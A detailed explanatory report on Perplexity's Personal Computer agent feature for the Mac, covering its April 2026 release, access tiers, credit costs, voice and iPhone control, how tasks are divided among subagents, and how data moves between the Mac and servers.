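# Perplexity's Personal Computer for the Mac: the April 2026 Release

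## What Perplexity released on 16 April 2026, and who could use it

Personal Computer is a feature of Perplexity's Mac app that lets AI agents read and change files on a user's computer, operate its apps and carry out multi-step tasks. Perplexity released it on 16 April 2026, at first mainly to subscribers who paid $200 a month. The company started in 2022 and became known for a search service that looks through the web and answers users' questions with links to its sources.

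An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files or sending messages, as well as producing text. Perplexity's help article *What is Computer?* distinguishes the company's search engine from its agent: "Perplexity answers your questions. Computer does your work." Its example is a request to research five competitors, compare their prices, make a slide deck and email it to the team. A search engine can help with the research and the comparison, but the agent also builds the slides and sends the email from the user's own Gmail account.

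Agents had become central to Perplexity's business by the spring. Asplund (2026), in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, an analysis for the investor research firm Sacra, reports that the company gave up on advertising and the mass market in February 2026. It had about 100 million monthly users, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT, and turned to professionals who would pay a lot to have work done for them. Sacra estimates that revenue rose 50% in March, after the first agent product came out, and reached an annual rate of $500 million in April. That is an outsider's estimate, but it helps explain why new features tend to arrive first on the most expensive plan.

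### Computer, Personal Computer, the Mac app and Comet

Perplexity's product names are easy to mix up. Perplexity Computer, or just Computer, is the agent system. It runs on Perplexity's servers and assigns parts of a task to different AI models. People use it through a web page or a phone. It can use online services such as Gmail and Slack through connectors, which are authorised links that let it work without operating the service's screen. It can't read a document on a user's laptop unless the user uploads it.

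Personal Computer removes that limit. MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026) quotes Perplexity as saying that it "gives that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens." Despite its name, the product is software and does not include a computer.

Users download and install the Perplexity Mac app, which includes Personal Computer alongside ordinary searches, conversations and dictation. Comet is a separate web browser that Perplexity released for the Mac and Windows in July 2025. Agents can operate Comet much as a person would, for instance to fill in a form on a website that has no connector.

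Perplexity does not always distinguish between these two meanings. *What is Personal Computer?*, a June 2026 help article by Castellano, defines Personal Computer as the Mac app, "rebuilt from the ground up around Computer", and describes Comet as its built-in browser. By that definition, anyone with the app has Personal Computer. But a person can install the app and search with it for months without ever having an agent work on a file, so the narrower meaning is more useful. Much of the confusion over who had access, in April and again in May, comes from using the name in both senses.

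### From the cloud to the Mac

Perplexity launched Computer on 25 February 2026 for subscribers to Max, its top plan. One attraction at the time was that Computer worked in the cloud, so customers could hand over a long job without giving an AI full control of a personal device. Fortune (2026), which interviewed chief executive Aravind Srinivas that day, compared Computer with OpenClaw, an agent that people often ran on a separate Mac mini with deep access to files and settings.

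Two weeks later, on 11 March, the company announced Personal Computer at Ask 2026, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026), the software would run continuously on a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, which customers would have to supply. Only Max subscribers could get it, and they had to join a waitlist.

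Perplexity's notes of 13 March, collected in Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), describe Personal Computer as "an always-on AI that runs on a dedicated Mac mini". They also announce the opening of Computer, the cloud system, to everyone on the $20 Pro plan. From mid-March, Pro subscribers therefore had Computer but not Personal Computer, a distinction that is easy to miss in the April coverage.

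Some people had the software before the official release on 16 April. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity released Personal Computer to all Max subscribers* (2026) mentions early-access invitations earlier that month.

By 16 April the hardware requirement had loosened. MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* reported that the app would run on any Mac with macOS 14 Sonoma or later, and that a Mac mini was now only recommended, for people who wanted the agent to run around the clock. The Mac does not need to be powerful, because Perplexity's servers do the heavy processing. Users download the app as a disk image from Perplexity's website. It is not in the Mac App Store, as Castellano notes, so it does not go through Apple's store review.

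### Who had access on the day

Perplexity announced the release in a post on X, which AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator* (2026) reproduces. The company wrote that it was rolling the feature out to "all Perplexity Max subscribers and everyone on the waitlist starting today." Read literally, that includes everyone on the waitlist, whatever plan they were on.

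Press reports disagreed on what this meant. Hall (2026), in *Perplexity's Personal Computer AI assistant feature launches on Mac for subscribers*, repeated the company's wording and added that the Pro plan included only the web-based Computer, not Personal Computer. MacRumors also ruled out Pro, but said that only Max subscribers would get access, starting with those on the waitlist. Engadget's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to Mac* said that all Max subscribers could start that day and that other users would follow "soon", starting with those on the waitlist.

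These accounts differ on when, or whether, a Pro subscriber who had joined the waitlist in March would get access. Perplexity's post suggests access from 16 April. MacRumors' version rules that out, and according to Engadget, the subscriber would have to wait a while longer.

In its 17 April notes, as recorded by Releasebot, Perplexity wrote that all Max subscribers now had access and that "full access is rolling out to all Pro subscribers."

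Perplexity said that every Max subscriber had access by 17 April, and no outlet disputes it. Pro subscribers as a group did not have access on 16 April but did on 7 May, when, according to 9to5Mac, Perplexity announced that all Pro and Max subscribers could use the feature. The 17 April sentence is best read as an early notice of that change. It could also mean that a few Pro accounts gained access in late April, but MacRumors and Engadget both reported, when covering the May expansion, that only Max subscribers had been able to use the feature until then.

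It is less certain whether people on the waitlist who did not pay for Max got access. Perplexity plainly promised access to "everyone on the waitlist" in its post, but it had restricted the product to Max subscribers when it opened the list in March, and its notes of 17 April describe Computer tasks as exclusive to Pro and Max. Someone on the free plan would therefore have had an app but no agent to run in it. At most, the promise covered Pro subscribers who had signed up, and the May reports count against even that. More likely, the post was loosely worded and the waitlist gave Max subscribers an earlier place in the queue.

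### What a first year cost

Perplexity sells Max for $200 a month or $2,000 a year, and offers the yearly plan only on its website. A subscriber who already owned a suitable Mac did not have to pay for anything else.

The release came at a bad time for anyone who wanted a dedicated Mac mini. The cheapest model, with an M4 chip and 256 gigabytes of storage, had a list price of $599 in April. MacRumors' *Apple Just Raised the Mac Mini's Starting Price* (2026) links to a report of 22 April that Apple's online store showed this model as unavailable. Apple dropped it around the start of May, which raised the starting price to $799 for the same chip with 512 gigabytes (Fortune, 2026). AppleInsider's *Mac mini pricing shifts* (2026) adds that the $599 version had been out of stock for roughly two weeks by then. It therefore sold out very close to Perplexity's release, and it is doubtful whether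 a customer who read the announcement on 16 April could still have ordered one from Apple. A week later the realistic price was $799, with a wait of weeks or months for delivery.

| First-year cost | Own Mac | New Mac mini at $599 | New Mac mini at $799 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max, twelve monthly payments | $2,400 | $2,999 | $3,199 |
| Max, one yearly payment | $2,000 | $2,599 | $2,799 |

These sums leave out sales tax, a screen and keyboard for the Mac mini, and any credits beyond the monthly allowance.

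Perplexity meters Computer's work in credits, which determine how much work the subscription covers. Work through Personal Computer draws on the same balance, while ordinary searches use no credits. Max subscribers receive 10,000 credits a month. Perplexity sells extra credits at 100 to the dollar, so the monthly allowance is worth $100 at the company's own prices, or half the subscription fee. The other half covers the rest of the plan, such as quicker access to new models and priority support.

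How many tasks 10,000 credits cover depends on the type of task. Perplexity's published credit ranges date from September 2026, so they are only a rough guide to April. A pitch deck with market sizing and financials falls in a class that takes 875 to 2,275 credits, so a month's allowance covers between four and eleven of them. The largest projects, such as video production or large-scale data collection, take 2,400 to 9,800 credits, and a single one can use up nearly the whole allowance. For light tasks, such as a summary of an earnings call, Perplexity's page gives a range of 15 to 70 credits in its opening summary but 100 to 350 in the table below it. A month's allowance covers at least 140 light tasks at the first range, but might cover only 28 at the second.

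Tasks pause when the credits run out and resume once the balance recovers. Automatic credit purchases are off unless the user turns them on, as was already the case in March, according to a user's account in HackerNoon's *A guide on how to save credits in Perplexity Computer*. By September, Max accounts also had a default cap of $200 a month on credit purchases, which users could raise to $5,000. A subscriber who reached the default cap every month would spend $4,800 a year on the subscription and credits together, twice the advertised price.

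Unused monthly credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. Perplexity restores credits when a task fails through an error on its side, but not when the agent finishes the job and the result is poor. New Max subscribers have also received a one-time bonus of 35,000 credits that expires after 30 days. The bonus brings the first month's total to 45,000 credits, four and a half times the normal allowance, so subscribers should expect to do less with the plan in later months.

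### Pro, Enterprise and Windows

For the first three weeks, Personal Computer was available almost exclusively to Max subscribers. On 7 May, Perplexity released a new Mac app and opened Personal Computer to Pro and Enterprise customers, as MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* reported. The company said it would retire its older Mac app in the following weeks.

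Everyone with a Mac could use the app, with its searches and dictation, but MacRumors stated that the agent still required a paid subscription. Headlines implied wider access, such as Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users*. Perplexity's own notes of 11 May also announced that Personal Computer was available on the Mac "for everyone".

The change cut the entry price from $200 a month to $20. Pro subscribers get no monthly credits and must buy them to pay for tasks, though new subscribers may receive a one-time bonus of 4,000 credits that expires after 30 days. Pro still costs less for a person who wants only the agent. At the rates Perplexity published in September, a Pro subscriber who buys 10,000 credits a month pays $120 in total, while the same number costs $200 on Max. The difference stays at $80 if both subscribers buy more credits. Max's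 larger sign-up bonus offsets some of that difference, but the rest is worth paying only if the customer values the plan's other benefits.

For company accounts, Asplund lists Enterprise Max at $325 a seat with 15,000 credits a month. Enterprise Pro has 500 credits a month, too few for a pitch deck at the high end of Perplexity's range.

Releasebot wrongly dates the release of Personal Computer for Windows to 26 April 2026, ten days after the Mac version. On 17 April Perplexity described the Windows version as "coming soon" and invited people to join a waitlist, and Releasebot first recorded the entry on 5 August. The entry's other contents also date from the summer. It includes the change of all Spaces, Perplexity's shared workspaces, into Projects, but the company was still adding features to Spaces on 4 May. It also mentions Brain, a memory system that Perplexity introduced in its notes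 of 13 July.

Perplexity announced the Windows version in early June. Riethmüller wrote in *Perplexity brings AI agent "Personal Computer" to Windows*, on the German technology site heise, that access would begin with Max and Enterprise Max subscribers. Product Hunt's listing from that week, *Perplexity Personal Computer for Windows*, offered it to subscribers on those plans who were also on the waitlist, so a few people may have had it in June. The general release came on 28 July, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI agent to Windows* (2026). The company's launch text, reproduced in TechSpot's *Perplexity AI*, limits access to Max and Enterprise Max.

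Windows users on the cheaper Pro plan, like Mac users before them, seem to have gotten access later than Max subscribers. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that access expanded from Max to Pro and that Windows 10 and 11 are supported. KOCPC is a weaker source than Perplexity's own text, and the date of the expansion is unclear.

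## Starting and directing a task by keyboard, voice or iPhone

At release, a subscriber could give Personal Computer an instruction by typing it into a bar that opens over the current app, saying it aloud, or sending it from an iPhone. Using the phone is the most demanding option, because the Mac has to be ready to work when nobody is sitting at it.

### The Command keys

The user opens Personal Computer by pressing both Command keys, then types a request in ordinary language. The shortcut works anywhere on the Mac, according to *Perplexity Launches ‘Personal Computer’ AI Assistant for Mac Users* (Abdullahi, 2026).

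Perplexity's first suggestions, in the 17 April notes that Releasebot collected, were short requests such as drafting an email to a named person, adding an event to the calendar and finishing a to-do list in Notes. iClarified's *Perplexity Launches 'Personal Computer' for Mac to Automate Desktop Workflows* (2026) explains the Notes example. With Notes open, the user presses both keys and asks Personal Computer to read the list and carry out the items. The agent breaks the work into steps and uses iMessage, email and other apps as needed. One typed sentence can therefore start a dozen unrelated jobs, and the user may not have reread the list before sending the request.

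The bar was called the "Command Bar" by 7 May, when Hall used the name in *Perplexity AI app introduces ‘all-new native Mac experience’ for Personal Computer*. It is easy to confuse with the command panel that Perplexity added to Computer in June. The panel is a menu of modes and skills, such as Deep Research, that appears when the user types a slash in Computer's text box.

### What "context aware" means

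Perplexity describes the interface as "Context aware" and says, in a line Abdullahi quotes, that "Computer sees your active app and surfaces the right tools automatically." For example, someone who opens the bar over Mail might see an offer to draft a reply. This saves some typing, but the user still decides what to ask for.

The agent can't work out which note matters, or what the user wants done with it, just from knowing that Notes is in front. To finish a to-do list, it must also read the list, and how much it can read from the screen depends on its permissions.

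A Mac app can find out which other app is in front without special permission, but it needs permission to read the contents of that app's windows. heise's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable* summarises Perplexity's setup instructions, which ask the user to grant the accessibility permission so that the app can control the Mac. Apple created this permission for tools such as screen readers. It lets an app read the text and labels in other apps' windows, press their buttons and type into them. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* explains that macOS shows an alert when an app first tries to use this access, and the user must then turn the permission on in the Privacy & Security settings.

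Capturing the screen requires another permission, which Apple describes in *Allow apps to use screen and audio recording*. heise's list of permissions omits it, but the list is incomplete, so the omission does not show that Personal Computer never captures the screen. Users can check in the Privacy & Security settings, which list every app that has asked to record the screen. Times of AI, a weaker source, includes Full Disk Access in the setup steps, but that permission covers stored files, not the screen.

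The accessibility permission is much broader than the quick actions need. A person who wants only the suggestions could reasonably refuse it, but the agent then couldn't operate most apps.

### Dictation and spoken commands

MacRumors reported at launch that Personal Computer responds to voice as well as text, and Perplexity listed "voice orchestration" among the new features in its notes of 17 April. The Mac app also offers dictation, which turns speech into text and leaves it in a text box, whereas a spoken command goes straight to the agent, which starts work.

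A misheard voice command to Personal Computer can do more harm than a misheard search query, which is likely at worst to produce a useless answer. If a user says "Send Anna the latest budget," the agent has to find a file, choose a recipient and send a message. If the software transcribes "Anna" as "Hannah," the budget may go to the wrong person unless the agent asks first.

Anyone with the Mac app can dictate, but spoken commands are part of Personal Computer and so need a paid plan. Dictation probably came before Personal Computer, because Matthew Cassinelli's *Set up Perplexity for Mac*, a set of automations that seems to be for the older app, includes one that presses Command-Shift-D to start dictating a search. Dictation and spoken commands both need the microphone, and Apple's *Allow use of the microphone and audio input* explains how to control which apps can use it.

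Perplexity gave few details of voice orchestration in April. Its notes of 6 November describe a much fuller Voice mode, which launched on 28 October according to Hall (2026), *Perplexity upgrades Mac app with ChatGPT-powered voice mode*. Pro and Max subscribers can use it to start tasks and move between several Computer sessions in one conversation. It uses an OpenAI model that listens while it speaks.

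### Sending work to the Mac from an iPhone

Perplexity's iPhone app had included a Computer tab since March, so subscribers could already start cloud tasks from a phone. Personal Computer extended those tasks to the Mac. A user on a train could ask the agent to sort a folder on a machine at home. Abdullahi adds that this required the latest iOS update.

According to Cult of Mac, the company promised in March that users would be able to control the system from any device, including a browser on a hotel laptop. Perplexity's April launch text, as Hall quotes it, mentions only the iPhone.

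An instruction from a phone also has to name the app, file or folder. At the Mac, "finish this list" may be enough because the open app provides some of the context.

MacRumors reported that users can start and manage tasks from the phone. Computer accepts new instructions while it works, and since April users have been able to stop one of its subagents without restarting the whole task. In March, Perplexity added a screen where users can pause or cancel each scheduled task. It is less clear whether they can pause a single task already running on a Mac, because the April notes describe only stopping and redirecting it.

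The agent may also stop on its own. According to HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users*, a task started from an iPhone runs in the background until it needs the user to approve or decide something. From 4 May, Computer also drafted a plan before any long or expensive task and waited for the user to accept it. Someone who starts a big task from a phone and doesn't check back could later find that the agent has only written a plan. A week later Perplexity announced better notifications for finished tasks and for when the agent needs an answer, which makes this less likely for anyone who leaves them on.

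### What two-factor authentication protects

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, often a six-digit code. Apple says 2FA on Apple accounts is meant to keep other people out even if they know the password. Perplexity mentioned 2FA in its launch text without explaining it, and journalists came to different conclusions about what it was for.

AppleInsider reported that sensitive actions require 2FA. If so, 2FA is a check on particular steps, such as sending a message, and the user might face it several times in one task. heise instead understood that Perplexity wants access to a connected smartphone, for example to confirm 2FA requests. heise called this probably the most dangerous step in the setup, and the worry is justified if the agent itself can answer such requests. A bank or email provider sends a code to a phone because a thief who controls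 the computer is unlikely to have the phone as well, and an agent that can use both removes that protection.

Perplexity's own wording suggests a simpler purpose for 2FA, which is to verify the user's identity when they connect from a phone, so that the agent can work on the Mac remotely. It says that when a user starts a task on an iPhone, Personal Computer "can operate on your desktop and local files using 2FA." Perplexity's help text supports this reading, since it describes 2FA as a way to secure sessions on a Mac mini. Neither text mentions codes from other services. AppleInsider's version could still be partly right, because Perplexity does promise approvals for sensitive actions, but those approvals authorize a particular action rather than verify the user's identity.

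How much protection this gives depends on how often the check happens. If the user passes it only once, when pairing the phone, anyone who later picks up that phone unlocked can send work to the Mac. A check at the start of every session would be safer but more tedious. The launch text does not specify the frequency.

### What "always on" requires

The phrase "always on" dates from March, when the product still required a dedicated Mac mini. In its notes from that month, Perplexity also said the software would watch for triggers, events that start a task without a new instruction. From April the product could run on other Macs, but there the agent was available only when the Mac was.

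For the agent to reach a Mac's files and apps at any hour, the Mac must have power and be awake, with its owner logged in and the Perplexity app running. It also needs an internet connection, both to receive instructions from a phone and, in April, to reach the models that decide what to do next. Voorhees (2026) points out in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* that the AI processing took place mainly in the cloud until September. In November, Perplexity added a fully local mode for Macs with enough memory. The account also needs credits, since tasks pause without them.

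Perplexity recommends a Mac mini because it easily meets most of these conditions. Techopedia explains that a desktop has no lid to close or battery to drain, and it stays connected in one place. The Mac mini is also Apple's cheapest desktop.

Buying a Mac mini is not enough, because Macs go to sleep by default some time after the display turns off, as MacRumors' *How to Stop Your Mac From Sleeping When the Display is Off* explains. Apple's *Mac User Guide* lists an option in the Energy settings of desktop Macs that prevents this. macOS can also restart a desktop Mac after a power cut, but if FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, is on, someone normally has to enter a password before any app can run. An owner who is abroad may lose access until somebody visits the machine.

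A MacBook can do the same job if it stays open, plugged in and awake. Closing the lid normally puts it to sleep unless it is connected to power and an external display. While it sleeps, steps that need its files or apps stop, but steps that use only the web or an online service can continue because they run on Perplexity's servers. The launch coverage does not explain whether an interrupted local step resumes automatically when the lid opens or the user has to ask again. AppleInsider wrote that ongoing processes can resume without relaunching, but did not describe what happens after sleep.

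### A file on a sleeping MacBook

iClarified's *Perplexity Highlights 24/7 Mac Mini Use While Expanding 'Computer' Platform* (2026) describes the ideal case: the user starts a task with several steps while out and returns to find the work done on the desktop. One of Perplexity's later example requests is harder. In its notes of 21 September, the company suggests asking from a phone for Computer to use "my MacBook" to update a slide deck from files in the Documents folder.

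If the MacBook is closed in a bag, the owner can still send the request from the phone, and the agent can plan the work and look up publicly available figures on the web. But it can't open the Documents folder or update the deck until the owner opens the lid. Apple's *Set sleep and wake settings for your Mac* mentions a macOS setting that wakes a Mac for network access, but Perplexity's launch text doesn't indicate that Personal Computer uses it, and a laptop in a bag may have no network connection.

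A Mac mini running at home would not help by itself, because it gives the agent constant access only to the files stored on it, and these files are on the MacBook. The owner would have to keep copies on the Mac mini, for instance by syncing both machines through iCloud Drive, and the latest changes would have to reach the Mac mini before the MacBook went to sleep. If the files are in an online service such as Google Drive, the agent can read them through a connector even when both Macs are asleep. Many tasks sent from a phone probably need only online files, and for those the cloud-based Computer, which Pro subscribers already had in April, was enough.

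## How a request is divided among agents, and where each part runs

Personal Computer passes a request from the keyboard or a phone to an AI model called the orchestrator. The orchestrator plans the task, divides it and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. In April 2026 the planning took place on servers, even when every file in the task was on the user's Mac.

### From a goal to a set of subagents

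According to Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents*, users describe the result they want, and the system divides the work into tasks and subtasks. A request for a report on a competitor might become a search for recent news, a search for prices and a draft of the text.

The orchestrator can then start a subagent for each part. A subagent is a model with its own instructions and a few tools, such as web search or file editing. It works in a loop in which the model writes out an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose what to do next. The loop ends when the model judges that its part is finished.

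Subagents can work at the same time. In Techzine's example, one agent drafts a document while another collects the data for it. Subagents also greatly reduce the amount of text the orchestrator has to process, which matters because a model can take in only a limited amount at once. A subagent can go through forty web pages and send back a single paragraph. But a subagent may have only the information the orchestrator gave it. If the instructions leave out a detail, such as the currency for a price comparison, the subagent can do its part well and still return a useless result.

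VentureBeat's *Perplexity launches Computer AI agent that coordinates 19 models* lists which model did what in February. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled planning and coding, Google's Gemini did in-depth research, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 searched widely and kept track of long texts. xAI's Grok handled small jobs where speed mattered, and two more Google models made images and video. Users could also assign parts to particular models.

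When a subagent runs into a problem, Computer may start another one to solve it, Techzine reports. If a shop's website fails to load, for example, the new subagent could look for the price elsewhere. When the task needs a decision, password or permission that only the user can give, Computer has to ask for it.

### The models at release

According to the notes that Releasebot collected, the default orchestrator by 17 April was Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to the February model. Users could choose OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. Subagents could use more than 20 models, and users could ask for a particular one in their request.

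The choice of orchestrator probably matters more than the choice of any one subagent, because a bad plan from the orchestrator affects every part of the task, not just the part given to one subagent.

On 4 May, 17 days after those notes, Perplexity began to replace Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 as the default for Pro and Max subscribers. Pro subscribers got Personal Computer three days later, so many of them started with a different planner from the one Max subscribers had used at launch. Reviews from April and late May may therefore disagree because the model changed, even if the reviewers gave Personal Computer the same task.

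Since July, Perplexity has let users switch orchestrators between messages in the same task, for example to a cheaper model once the difficult reasoning is done. In September it added effort levels, from Light to Ultra, so users can indicate how hard a task is and let Perplexity choose the model.

Users can stop or redirect a subagent in the middle of a task, whichever model coordinates the work. For example, someone who notices that a research agent is comparing laptops instead of monitors can correct it. But the user has to be watching, and a new instruction can interrupt work that was going well. In November Perplexity added an option on the web version of Computer to hold new messages until the current turn ends.

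### A to-do list in Notes

Perplexity's main example at launch was the to-do list in Notes. "In fact, you can ask it to DO your to-do list," the company wrote, as quoted by Engadget. According to The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity begins the rollout of the Personal Computer for Mac* (2026), the product is meant for work "too messy for a chat box" and too repetitive to keep doing by hand. A to-do list fits that description because its items have little in common and most are only a few words long.

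Suppose the note contains these four lines:

- Reply to Priya: yes to lunch on Thursday
- Dentist, 12 May, 3 pm
- Find the cheapest 27-inch 4K monitor
- Update the office budget

The list is invented, and the table is a hypothetical example of how the April system could have divided it. The Mac app first has to read the note and send its text to the orchestrator.

| Item | Agent | Tool | On the Mac | On a server |
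|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Priya | Writing subagent | Mail | The app finds Priya's message and sends the reply | A model reads the message and writes the reply |
| Dentist | Scheduling subagent | Calendar | The app creates the entry | A model works out the title, date and time |
| Monitor | Research subagent | Web search | Nothing, unless the agent needs the Comet browser | A model searches for monitors and compares prices |
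| Office budget | Spreadsheet subagent | Files and Numbers | The app opens the spreadsheet and saves the changes | A model reads the figures and decides what to change |

Three of the four items need the Mac, but all four need a model on a server. Even for the dentist's appointment, a model has to recognize "12 May, 3 pm" as a date and time. That item is so short that the orchestrator might handle it directly, without starting a subagent. The reply to Priya could also go through a Gmail connector, in which case the Mac would do nothing more for it after the app had read the list.

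To edit the budget, the subagent's model, which runs on a server, first sends the Mac app a request for files with "budget" in their names. The app searches the folders it can open and sends back what it finds. The model selects a file and requests its contents. The app reads the spreadsheet and sends the figures to the server, while the file itself stays in its folder. The model then returns the changes, and the app writes them into the file.

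The reply, the appointment and the monitor search can start at the same time. The budget may have to wait for the search if the user wants to include the monitor's price, and the list doesn't make clear whether they do.

### Should the agent guess or ask?

The note "Update the office budget" is ambiguous in two ways. There might be two likely files, such as "Office budget 2026" and "Office budget 2026 revised". It is also unclear what to change. The user may want to add the monitor, or may have been thinking only of last month's electricity bill.

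A subagent can help choose the right file by checking which one the user edited last, but it may find nothing on the Mac that shows what the user wanted to change.

Whether a guess is reasonable depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much trouble a mistake would cause. Suppose the agent guesses correctly four times out of five, and a wrong edit takes the user 20 minutes to notice and fix. Guessing then takes up four minutes of the user's time on average, while answering a question takes perhaps half a minute, so the agent should ask. With the dentist, it should assume without asking that the appointment is for the coming May, since a mistake is unlikely and the user could easily spot it in the calendar.

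When the user is away, an answer to a question may take hours, but only the budget has to wait for it. The best approach is to finish the other three items and then ask one specific question, such as "Should I add the $280 monitor to 'Office budget 2026 revised'?" The user can answer that from a phone with one word.

Computer can ask users questions, and in June Perplexity moved these into the box where users type, alongside requests for approval and sign-in. Perplexity doesn't explain in its notes when Computer asks and when it guesses. One of the prompts it suggested that month includes an instruction to "ask me for direction" if Computer needs more context, so users probably should not rely on it to ask unprompted. Users who give it a to-do list can add a similar line or clarify any vague items.

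The plan previews added in May would also expose a wrong guess, since the user could see which file the agent was about to change. But a list of four small errands may not be long or expensive enough to trigger a preview.

### What "local" means

Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac* quotes Perplexity's launch description of the product as "elegantly hybridizing the local and server environments for maximum security and productivity". AppleInsider described the agent as "running locally". Neither description makes clear which parts of a task stay on the Mac. That depends on four separate things: which machine holds the file, which carries out the action, which runs the model that reads the file, and which produces the plan.

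| | April 2026 | Hybrid Compute, September 2026 | Fully local mode, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Mac | Mac | Mac |
| Action on the file | Mac | Mac | Mac |
| Model that reads the file | Server | Mac, for steps the user keeps private | Mac |
| Plan | Server | Server | Mac |

The table applies to a file on the user's own disk. If the file is in Google Drive, for example, a copy is already on Google's servers before any agent accesses it.

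In April, Personal Computer could open and change files where they were stored on the Mac. But MacTech quotes Perplexity as saying that "the planning and execution of heavier tasks" happened in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computing environment on Perplexity's servers. The product was therefore not local in the sense that most people worried about privacy would have in mind. Engadget gives one reason for the arrangement: it reduces the strain on the Mac.

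Even the most powerful Mac could not have run the orchestrator, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not let customers download Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4.

Perplexity's phrase "heavier tasks" is consistent with some light work running on the Mac. For instance, the app can move a file between folders without a server, but in April a model on a server still had to determine where the file should go.

How much of a file leaves the Mac depends on the task. To sort a Downloads folder, an agent may need only the names and types of the files, but if the names are uninformative, like "scan0012.pdf", it has to read the contents too. Summarising a document or checking a contract against current law requires the whole text. Users can limit what is sent by giving the agent access to fewer folders, but a model on a server can't summarise a document it has no access to.

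Gadget Hacks pointed out that Perplexity's announced safeguards, such as approvals and a record of each session, did not make clear which data stayed on the device and which went to Perplexity or to other companies' models. The criticism was fair, because a user could approve every email an always-on agent sent and still not know how much of the mailbox it had read on a server.

### What Perplexity may do with the content

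According to a Perplexity help article on data collection, the company collects data from Free, Pro and Max users to train AI models while a setting named "AI data retention" is on. The setting is on by default, and users can turn it off on the Preferences page of their account settings. Perplexity promises never to train on data from Enterprise accounts.

Despite its misleading name, the setting controls whether Perplexity may use the data for training, not whether data leaves the Mac. With the setting off, the April version would still have sent the budget figures to a server, because the model could not have updated the spreadsheet without them.

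ConductAtlas' *Perplexity Privacy Policy*, a digest of the company's 2026 policy, lists prompts, uploads and generated outputs among the data that Perplexity uses to improve or create its services and models. The policy excludes the content of emails from training. In the example, Perplexity could use the budget for training but not Priya's message. It's less clear whether the exclusion covers an email that the user has pasted into a note.

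ConductAtlas found nothing in the policy about whether opting out of training covers data Perplexity has already collected. Users who object to training can avoid the question by changing the setting before their first task.

Some of the content also goes to other companies, since Perplexity relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In an older help article, *Are third-party model providers training on my data?*, Gomez writes that Perplexity's agreements forbid these companies to train on the data, and that the companies do not retain it. The ban on training is reassuring if it still holds, but the promise about retention may no longer apply to every model. According to Perplexity's September notes, access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depends partly on an account's "data-retention eligibility", which suggests that the terms now differ from model to model.

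Nuñez (2026), in *Your files stay put*, asked Perplexity in September how it used customers' data for training. A spokesperson replied that the company was "not using it for post training" anywhere, and promised to follow up with details for accounts outside Enterprise. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a very large body of text, so the answer doesn't rule out using the data for other training. It's also hard to reconcile with a setting that collects data for training by default. Until Perplexity explains the difference, it is safer for Pro and Max users to assume that the setting works as the help article describes. Enterprise customers can negotiate contracts under which Perplexity retains no data.

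### Hybrid Compute

On 1 September Perplexity released Hybrid Compute, which lets a model on the Mac do the sensitive parts of a task. The company had announced in June that it was working on the feature, according to 9to5Mac's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*.

A hybrid task still begins in the cloud, where the orchestrator breaks down the request and sends web research and difficult reasoning to cloud models. When a step needs a private file, the orchestrator hands it to a subagent on the Mac, which uses a smaller model stored there. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, told reporters that during such a step "none of those tokens go to the cloud."

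Perplexity's Privacy Gate, a filter that runs on the Mac, decides what counts as sensitive. MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026) explains that the filter checks prompts, tool results, memory and logs before anything reaches the cloud. It looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. When it finds any, the user can choose to run that part of the task on the Mac or, as MacStories notes, let a cloud model have the flagged data.

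Perplexity has published a model, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, that appears to be the one the gate uses. Its model card describes a version of the open model Qwen3 with about 600 million parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). That is tiny by current standards, so the model can check text quickly on an ordinary Mac. One part labels individual tokens to mark where a name or number begins and ends, and another rates how sensitive the conversation is.

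Labelling tokens works best for information with a recognisable form, such as a phone number, but many business secrets have no such form. "We will close the Leeds office in June" contains no personal data, but a company might care about it much more than about a customer's address. The rating for the conversation may catch some of these. The gate can also be too cautious. In the to-do list, Priya's name alone might trigger it, and users who see too many warnings tend to click through them.

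Hybrid Compute would handle the office budget much better than the April version did. A subagent on the Mac could read the figures and make the change, and the orchestrator would need only confirmation that the work was done. If the user wanted to include the monitor, the cloud would send its price to the Mac, and the Mac would not have to send back anything from the spreadsheet.

Perplexity showed reporters a harder example, in which a lawyer updated a draft brief using privileged files on a Mac while a cloud agent searched for public case law. The company told Nuñez that only anonymised legal questions left the Mac. That is better than sending the files, but if the facts of a case are unusual enough, a question without names can still reveal which case it is about or what the lawyer plans to argue.

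In another demonstration, the owner of a pottery shop started a marketing analysis on an iPhone during an Uber ride. Computer asked for permission to access the Mac at the studio, where a subagent reviewed customer interviews and revenue figures. Cult of Mac reports that the Mac has to be on and running the app. Hybrid tasks start in the cloud and the filter runs on the Mac, so it's sensible to keep client names out of a request typed on a phone.

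#### Requirements and limits

Hybrid Compute needs a Mac with Apple silicon and macOS 15 or later. In its fact sheet of 1 September, which MacTech reproduces, Perplexity said the feature works on any such Mac and runs best with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. But in its notes of 21 September, the company gave 24 gigabytes as the minimum.

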